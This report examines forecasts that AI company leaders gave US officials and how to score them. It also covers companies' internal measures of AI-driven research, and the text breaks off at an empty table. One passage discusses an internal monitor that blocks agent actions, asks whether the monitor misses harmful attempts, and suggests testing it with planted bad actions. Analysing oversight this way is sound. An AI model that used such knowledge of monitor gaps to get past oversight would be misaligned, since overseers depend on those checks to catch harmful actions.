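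Even a costly delay would be evidence mainly of how Anthropic's leaders see the risks, and only weak evidence of how powerful the next model will be. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. A second postponement would be stronger evidence than the first, particularly if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime.

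## Predictions made to officials compared with what followed

Only the outcome shows whether a prediction was right, though a company's motives can give officials reason to doubt it beforehand. Several predictions that company leaders made to officials in Washington between 2023 and 2025 were for dates that had arrived, or nearly arrived, by December 2026.

### How to score a prediction

An official who wants to score a prediction later should write down the exact words, the task, the date and the speaker's confidence. Someone other than the company should then provide the result.

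A test built by an outside organisation isn't necessarily independent of the company being tested. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, barred Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the announcement. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, though Epoch withheld some and said the company had verbally agreed not to train on the others. The score may have been sound, but an official who heard it in a briefing would have had to ask who paid for the test and who had seen the answers.

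The usual measure for a forecast with a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an executive tells a committee that there is a 70% chance that a released model will complete half of a fixed set of day-long programming tasks by the end of next year. The executive scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a model does this and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Someone who says 50% for every forecast always scores 0.25.

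Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. An executive who believes the chance is 40% and says so can expect a score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Saying 90% instead raises this to 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. If officials kept such scores and companies knew it, executives would have a little more reason to give their real estimates in briefings.

Hardly any claims made in briefings include a probability, and many lack a date or a defined task. For these, officials can only check whether the ability appeared and, if so, when. The company was wrong about timing if the ability arrived earlier or later than predicted, and wrong about direction if the ability never existed or if progress stalled or reversed.

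The table separates what company leaders said in private from what is on the public record.

| Case | Known words from private meetings | Words on the public record | When the claim came due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, summer 2024 | None | OpenAI's announcement of o1, September 2024 | On release |
| Agents, January 2025 | Kevin Weil's "30 minutes to 30 days", which the press later quoted | OpenAI's launch claims, February 2025 | On release |
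| Biological risk, July 2023 | None, only Anthropic's account of how officials reacted | Dario Amodei's written and spoken Senate testimony | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Powerful AI, March 2025 | None | Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | Late 2026 to 2027, depending on the wording |

### The reasoning model of 2024

Nothing OpenAI told national security officials about Strawberry has become public. The available description comes from The Information, which called the model a technical breakthrough that could help with complex tasks, such as the mathematics problems chatbots had struggled with. Press reports that August also said people working on it hoped to release a version as soon as the autumn.

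OpenAI released a preview of the model, named o1, on 12 September. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024), the company called o1 "a new level of AI capability" for complex reasoning. It also acknowledged that o1 couldn't yet browse the web or accept uploaded files. OpenAI was trying to raise billions of dollars at the time, so it had a strong incentive to make the advance sound large.

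The advance was large, at least on tests. OpenAI reported that the new model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for its predecessor. The first public version of o1 also raised Epoch's Capabilities Index, an outside measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, from 130.0 to 135.9. GPT-4 had scored 125.8 in March 2023, so this gain was larger than that of the previous year and a half. Even so, the report in The Washington Times opened with a stronger claim than OpenAI's own, saying that the company's models could reason at the level of doctoral students.

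If OpenAI told officials that summer that it had found a way to make models much better at reasoning, it was right, but any prediction that competitors would need years to catch up would have proved wrong within about four months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and said it roughly matched o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. Meyer noted that benchmark results supported this. Officials deciding on export controls would have needed to know how long the lead would last at least as much as how good the model was.

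### The agents previewed in January 2025

*OpenAI's latest D.C. deal* (Axios, 2025) gave the end of March as the date for the new capabilities. OpenAI launched Deep Research eight weeks earlier, on 2 February.

OpenAI claimed more for the tool in the briefing than it did in public. Weil told officials it could handle research that would take a person up to 30 days. The Washington Times reported that at the public launch, OpenAI promised the tool would do in tens of minutes what would take a person several hours, and that Altman wrote on X that it could do tasks that take "hours/days". Weil may have been speaking loosely, and one example proves little, but an official could have caught the difference by reading the launch announcement that weekend.

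A journalist tested Deep Research by asking it for a report on how it works and how it compared with Google's version, the kind of background he would want before writing a column. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* is favourable, as its title suggests, but it also warns that some of the tool's mistakes are quite embarrassing.

In the advance publicity, Axios had imagined more capable "super-agents" that could analyse an investment better than a team of people, organise a company retreat down to the private dining room, and build payment software from scratch. Deep Research did a modest version of the first task. Operator, which OpenAI had released as a research preview a week before the session, could do a small part of the second. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* describes a live demonstration in which Operator could shop for groceries, look for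 concert tickets and book a table at a restaurant.

Outside measurements exist for the third example, software. METR, a non-profit research group, gives models about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimates the time horizon at which they succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still more than four times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes.

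These numbers also show why Weil's sentence needed a success rate. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80%. This implies that β is about 0.58, which lets us calculate the chance of success for tasks of other lengths.

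| Time a skilled person needs | Implied chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 22% |
| 240 hours (30 working days) | 9% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because METR has no task longer than 30 hours. A mistake that METR later corrected had also made the curve fall too gently. But on these figures, a company could truthfully say that its model "can do" a month's work even though the model fails nine times out of ten. The table can't show how often Deep Research succeeded, because Opus 4.5 came out ten months after Weil spoke and METR's tasks aren't research reports.

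By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon, at just under 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this figure drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has published, mainly because Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few AI research tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR's margins of error often reach a factor of two in both directions. It had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision. He also warned against reading it as the length of time an AI can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

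In early 2026, models could complete perhaps half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about a day. They were far more capable than any model on sale in January 2025, but still fell well short of an agent that reliably delivers finished payment software.

Mark Zuckerberg had made a bolder forecast in public. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could effectively be "a sort of midlevel engineer". The date is clear, but "effectively" and "sort of" make the forecast hard to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that even Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its own entry-level researchers, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That argument concerned researchers rather than engineers, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Still,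 if Zuckerberg meant an AI that could replace a mid-level engineer, he was almost certainly too early.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity experts for six months and found that models at the time could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make a weapon, but incompletely and unreliably.

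Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, extrapolated from there. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. That range is wide, and even an exact figure wouldn't establish how much computing a model needs before it can coach an amateur through laboratory work, so predicting dangerous ability from these inputs was a matter of judgment.

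In his written testimony, he claimed that models two to three years away posed "a substantial risk" of filling in all the missing pieces, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he read his shorter opening statement aloud (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the written testimony, had already said that several witnesses put the timeline at two years and that it might be shorter. The warning thus lost its condition and its timeline was shortened at a public hearing where everyone had the written testimony.

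Anthropic also privately briefed government officials on the study. Amodei testified that all of them found the results "disquieting", and he offered any senator a more detailed private briefing. What Anthropic showed the officials is not public.

Amodei's phrase "substantial risk" can't be scored precisely because it doesn't give a probability. If the event didn't happen, a senator who took the phrase to mean 20% would give him a good Brier score of 0.04, while one who took it to mean 60% would give him a poor score of 0.36.

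The companies' later decisions support his forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development, a finding it said it had validated in exercises with the US and UK government institutes. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its biological capability threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent in July, and both decisions came within two years of the testimony. But both companies described these decisions as precautions and said they had no proof that the models could do what the thresholds described. Anthropic was also judging the outcome of its own chief executive's forecast.

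The best independent evidence suggests otherwise. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

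Those percentages represent about four people versus five, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But it took place at the start of Amodei's two-to-three-year window, and the models released later in that window were considerably stronger.

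In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, one of those models, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, though it didn't think the model had reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This finding differs from Amodei's 2023 warning that AI would widen the range of people capable of an attack, because a well-resourced group is already capable of one or close to it.

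His condition about guardrails makes the outcome even harder to judge, because the leading American companies added them. DeepSeek's R1 comes closest to a test of what happens without them. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious, but lacked the dangerous abilities themselves. R1 therefore doesn't show what would happen if a stronger model lacked effective guardrails.

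Amodei was right that models would become much more useful for this kind of work. Nobody has publicly shown that by July 2026 they could supply everything an amateur lacked, but that doesn't refute his claim of a "substantial risk". The lack of an attack doesn't refute it either, because he was predicting what AI would make possible, not what people would do with it. His wording leaves open whether he was right or a few years early.

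### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic predicted the arrival of "powerful AI". It defined this as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person working on a computer, reason on its own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

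The date is less clear than the definition, because it changes from text to text.

| Text | Wording | When it would be false |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, on research trends | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Arguably never |
| Submission, introduction | It "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Anthropic's web summary | "We expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Spring 2027 |
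| Semafor's report | Amodei expects it to reach consumers as early as 2026 | Arguably never |

On the date, at least, Anthropic's submission to the White House used the cautious "could", while the summary on its website used the firmer "we expect". Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* added that consumers would get these systems, which neither of Anthropic's texts promises. Saying that Anthropic promised the government superhuman AI by 2026 would misquote the submission, but it is fair to hold the company to the sentence on its website.

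None of the four versions had failed by December 2026. The evidence so far is strongest for intellectual ability in mathematics, where the main example is OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, but the prediction was about most disciplines. METR's measurements support AI working alone for hours but not weeks, and only in software and AI research. Agents have used web browsers since Operator, but using some websites is much less than using any program a person can. The evidence is weakest for laboratory equipment and robots.

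In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher, which also suggests that AI was still far from the level of a Nobel laureate. Anthropic had an interest in that judgment, since it supported the company's finding that the model posed little risk. It has released stronger models since. But with training of its next frontier model postponed until January 2027, Anthropic is unlikely to fulfil the forecast by early 2027 unless an existing model is much better than the public evidence suggests. A competitor could still do so. The forecast looks likely to fail for "early 2027" but remains quite possible for "during this Administration".

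In the submission, Anthropic also projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. It asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by the same year, so a high estimate helped its case. Outsiders can check the projection against records of grid connections and utility contracts, which makes it much easier to verify than the prediction of "powerful AI". An official should still have asked whether "by 2027" meant the start or the end of the year.

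Anthropic also forecast dramatic advances over the following two to four years, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. The advance in cybersecurity came after about one year, with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Errors of timing and of direction

The companies did not clearly get the direction of change wrong in any of the four cases. Reasoning models, agents and biological knowledge all improved, as the companies had said they would. The companies deserve only limited credit, because AI had been improving quickly for years and anyone could have predicted that this would continue.

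A harder test is whether the companies told officials anything that public trends didn't already show. METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 gives about 146 minutes for November. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, and even the bottom of its margin of error was 170. The unnamed insiders who told Axios in January 2025 that progress was exceeding projections were therefore right about the pace. Their claim was vague but informative, and it has held up much better than the accompanying talk of super-agents.

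The companies' claims look weakest on timing. If Weil's 30 days meant that a model would succeed half the time, the software measurements suggest that he was describing, in the present tense, something two to three and a half years away. Going from 12 hours to 240 takes a little over four doublings. That would happen around spring 2027 at the 89-day pace METR found for models since 2024, or around summer 2028 at the older seven-month pace. Both dates assume that the trend continues and that software tasks are a fair guide to research.

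An error of two or three years in a prediction matters more for some decisions than for others. A city that builds a power line three years early wastes some money, and a laboratory that tightens its controls on dangerous materials early loses very little. A labour department that retrains workers for jobs that haven't changed yet may do real harm. Officials should ask how wrong the predicted date could be before the policy became a mistake.

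A company can also use "right direction, wrong date" to excuse missed predictions indefinitely. If it always predicts a breakthrough in two years, it will eventually be right if the breakthrough ever comes. An official can prevent this by asking, when the company makes the prediction, what result by what date would make it admit it was wrong.

Two of the four cases concern OpenAI, two concern Anthropic, and none concern Google DeepMind, which is too few to establish how reliable any company is. Even five forecasts with numerical probabilities would not be enough. If a company gives each of five events a 90% chance and its estimates are accurate, there is still about an 8% chance that three or fewer of them happen.

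The predictions that are publicly known are also unrepresentative, because companies repeat the ones that came true and failed ones from private meetings usually go unreported. Company leaders may be more careful in private than in public, or much less careful, and Weil's one sentence isn't enough to tell which.

### Outside experts have also been wrong

Outsiders' forecasts are also an unreliable standard for judging the companies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found in 2026 that benchmark scores were rising faster than its median expert had expected. An official who relied on the median expert instead of the companies' claims would have underestimated the next models' scores.

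Even forecasters who are close to the data can underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, a researcher who later joined METR published forecasts for the year. A month later, the researcher wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 soon had a measured time horizon more than twice as long as the best in mid-January.

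Academics with no product to sell can be just as vague as executives. At the July 2023 hearing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio testified that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades". Hardly any outcome in his lifetime could prove that prediction wrong.

A high benchmark score often doesn't translate into useful work, so experts can underestimate scores while companies overestimate practical usefulness. In the biology trial, models with extensive knowledge of biology did not measurably help novices complete the laboratory work. Officials could ask a company and an outside forecaster, on the same day, for probabilities on the same two written questions, one about a benchmark and one about a practical result. After a dozen such pairs, they would begin to see whether the company's private knowledge improved its forecasts.

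## Companies' own measurements of research progress

A company's forecasts depend partly on its estimate of how much AI already speeds up its own research, and this is the hardest of its claims to check. Officials can have someone test a finished model or wait to see whether a prediction comes true, but the research takes place inside the company, with tools nobody else has, and the company chooses how to measure it. Checking the estimate also requires knowing how fast the research would have gone without AI, which even the company can't observe. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, and that existing benchmarks don't fill the gap.

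### The share of code that Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic introduced its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of production code that its records attributed to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the records have gaps and because other automatic tools, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

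The table lists five other percentages. Fortune (2026) reported the first three in January, and Anthropic's June post gives the other two.

| Share written by AI | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 100% | The code of one Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny |
| About 90% | The software of Claude Code itself |
| 70% to 90% | Code across the company, according to a spokesperson |
| 90% or more | Code including scripts and experiments, as Anthropic's leaders estimated publicly |
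| More than 80% | Lines merged into production in May 2026 |

A senator who hears that AI now writes "all the code" at Anthropic may be hearing a true statement about one man.

Whether an old prediction came true also depends on which code is counted. In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took him to mean only code at Anthropic, and still doubted seven months later that it had happened. After 14 months, Anthropic was reporting only "more than 80%" of merged lines. With scripts and experiments included, its leaders could say he had been right, though late.

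None of these percentages measures speed. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to spend four years on them, so the fixes made its software more reliable but didn't save four years of work.

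Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The poll is decent evidence that the gain feels large to staff, but weaker evidence of its actual size, because respondents had to imagine doing the same projects without AI.

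### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic moved from measuring code to measuring research as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* was meant to let the public follow how much of the work AI does, how well staff oversee it and where the computing power goes. The main figure, the R&D Automation Index, rates different research and development tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI plays no part at level 0. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved.

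By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic did not rate Claude as fully autonomous in any of the areas measured, so "leads" is a generous term, and the 26% does not refer to research that Claude did alone.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model could credit Claude with finishing a task that an engineer later had to redo, or miss help that Claude gave outside the records. The rise from February to August is more reliable than the 26% figure if the same model applied the same rules in both months. If a newer model rated the August work, part of the rise could come from the change of model. People could check for this by rating a random sample of the work from each month.

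Claude's share of the work can also rise because the total amount of work grows. If Anthropic's staff do the same 100 units of work as before and Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, even though the original work is no faster. Anthropic's description of long-deferred cleanup and exploratory tools suggests that some of Claude's work is of this kind, though probably not most of it.

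How tasks are weighted can matter even more. If 26 of 100 tasks take an hour each and the other 74 each take an eight-hour day, the 26 tasks make up about 4% of the total hours.

Anthropic's oversight figures also need careful interpretation. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor missed many harmful attempts. The system also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Outsiders would learn more about the monitor's reliability if someone planted known bad actions among the agents' work and reported how many it caught.

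### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, by the company's own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

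The definition is modest, and OpenAI published figures that show its limits. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60 of every 100 such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help.

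An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, which could easily overstate the agents' success rates, since work with a clear right answer is often easier to automate. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It compared tasks of similar length, so the rise is not just a result of researchers handing over easier work.

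Anthropic also publishes success rates, but they aren't comparable to OpenAI's. It reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and a session counted as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the agent. OpenAI counts a task as a success even if someone had to intervene.

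By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for less time in total than people worked. This ratio compares running time rather than results, so four agents that spend a day on the same failed idea count as four workdays. The median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at OpenAI's customer prices, which shows that researchers find agents useful enough to run all day but not how much sooner their projects finish.

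OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which Epoch calls a best first attempt. Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI expected overall research to speed up by less than these figures had risen, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

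The same post shows how one accurate number can mislead an official about a slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power used for reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. An official who heard only the first figure would think OpenAI had cut this kind of training by more than half, when it had mostly moved the work to other models.

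### How both accounts can be true

Anthropic's safety documents suggest a smaller speed-up from AI than its figures on code do. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and hadn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

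These statements can be true at the same time as the 80%. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 40 are coding, and AI makes the coding five times faster. The coding now takes eight days and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 68 days instead of 100. The work as a whole is 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.47 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then

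overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The shares and speeds here are invented for illustration.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast | Coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5.00 |

If coding is 40% of the work, even instant coding can't double the pace, because the other 60% still takes as long as before. Anthropic mentions this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and says human review has already become a bottleneck because Claude now produces more code than people can easily review.

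The poll's fourfold gain in staff output is also consistent with the company as a whole moving less than twice as fast, as long as staff output accounts for less than two thirds of what limits progress. Much of the rest is likely to be computing power, because a researcher who finishes the code in a morning may still wait a week for chips to run the experiment.

The formula assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, which may not be true. If easier coding lets researchers try an idea on a small scale before using scarce computing power on it, the gain could be larger than shown in the table. If nearly everyone is already waiting for chips, the gain could be close to zero.

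An official given only the 80% figure would think the company had almost automated itself, while one told only that research was "not twice as fast" might think little had changed. Research 1.5 times as fast would also fit that second description, yet it would produce 18 months of progress in a year. Neither official would have heard anything false. Anthropic has published both figures, but a private briefing might include only the one that suited the company.

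Outside estimates from 2026 have a similar pattern. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only about 1.15 times. The formula gives these numbers if engineering is roughly a third of the work. The essay also guesses that Anthropic's staff gain more than OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind's less than either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He thinks the clearest sign of one would be benchmark results that start to curve upwards, which officials can look for without asking a company. Both authors were making informed guesses without access to the companies' internal records.

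### Experiments on AI doing research

Companies also test directly whether models can do pieces of research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

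Anthropic warned against treating the figure of 52 as a real speed-up in training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. METR's test on code with much less room shows how large this effect can be. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an AI newsletter, reports that METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among volunteers to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had been finding improvements of about 1%, each at an estimated cost of $2,500. With up to $10,000 of computing per model, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained 1% to 1.5%.

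METR used the results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which agents become more expensive than people at solving the same problem. For the better models, it was in the low thousands of dollars, so the newer models had become roughly competitive with people on small improvements to well-optimised code. This is progress, since earlier models had managed nothing, but it is far less than 52 times. A frontier company's main training code probably resembles the speedrun more than the exercise, because experts have already spent years on it.

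Anthropic also tested its models' judgment. The company found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025.

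These were moments when the person was already known to have chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in a quarter of real decisions and strongly in the rest, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions about 31% of the time. Anthropic reports the 20% result in a footnote, and an executive could easily leave it out of a short briefing to a senator.

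Claude did best in an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's results and those of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make progress on a research question when they have a score to measure it by, but much of a senior researcher's work is deciding what to measure.

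### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report and promised a further review if the changes materially affected METR's opinions.

For an assessment in October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of their progress, and let it interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported on 6 November that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could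 speed up further by default.

"Twice as quickly as a year earlier" is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not doubled its pace, because the two use different baselines. The first is the company a year ago, when it had fewer chips and already used AI. The second is how fast the company would move today without AI. Suppose AI made research 1.2 times as fast in 2025 and makes it 1.8 times as fast now, so that its contribution grew by half. If more chips and staff added another third, the company would be moving 1.5 × 1.33, or about 2, times as fast as a year earlier, although AI makes it only 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI.

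Outsiders can't replace these invented numbers with real ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to achieve it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

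METR's assessment is still the best independent evidence on the subject, because its staff saw the data and could tell readers when a conclusion depended on something redacted. The public has to trust METR's judgment about the redacted material, but officials might be able to examine it themselves. They could ask Anthropic to show them the evidence in confidence, with METR's researchers present to explain where they disagreed about it.

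### Figures an official should ask for

An official who hears a percentage in a briefing can ask five questions about it. A company that has done the measurement should be able to answer them within a few days.

| Subject | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Definition | What does a person still have to do in a task that you count as "led" by AI or successful? |
| Denominator | Is this a share of lines, tasks, working hours or money, and does it include work nobody would have done without AI? |
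| Trend | What was the figure six and 12 months ago, by the same method? |
| Human help | How many tasks failed, and how often did staff step in on the others? |
| Rater | Who or what judged the results, and how often did people agree on a random sample? |

The official should then ask for a range for how much AI is speeding up the whole company, and ask what holds the company back most.

Financial records could provide a check on the answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the capital share of spending on AI research, roughly the portion spent on computing rather than people. Accountants already record this, so it depends less on a model's judgment of another model's work. The share should rise as AI takes over work from staff, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or the company trains a bigger model,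 so an official would need to know the reasons for any change.

Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up new capabilities more than it speeds up safety work. Few figures are available so far. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety in one week of July 2026, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. It cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. An official could ask for both percentages for every week of the year, along with the number of people working on safety.

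## Government and independent tests of the models

Officials who have a model tested can rely less on the company's own figures. They still depend on the company for access to the model, and usually for time to test it before release. How informative a result is depends on details that rarely fit into a briefing, such as how many attempts the testers allowed and whether the safety filters were on.

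### How testers turn a claim into a result

If an executive tells a committee that a new model can break into a company's computer network without help, testers have to narrow that claim before they can test it, and each stage of the work can go wrong.

| Stage | What the testers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
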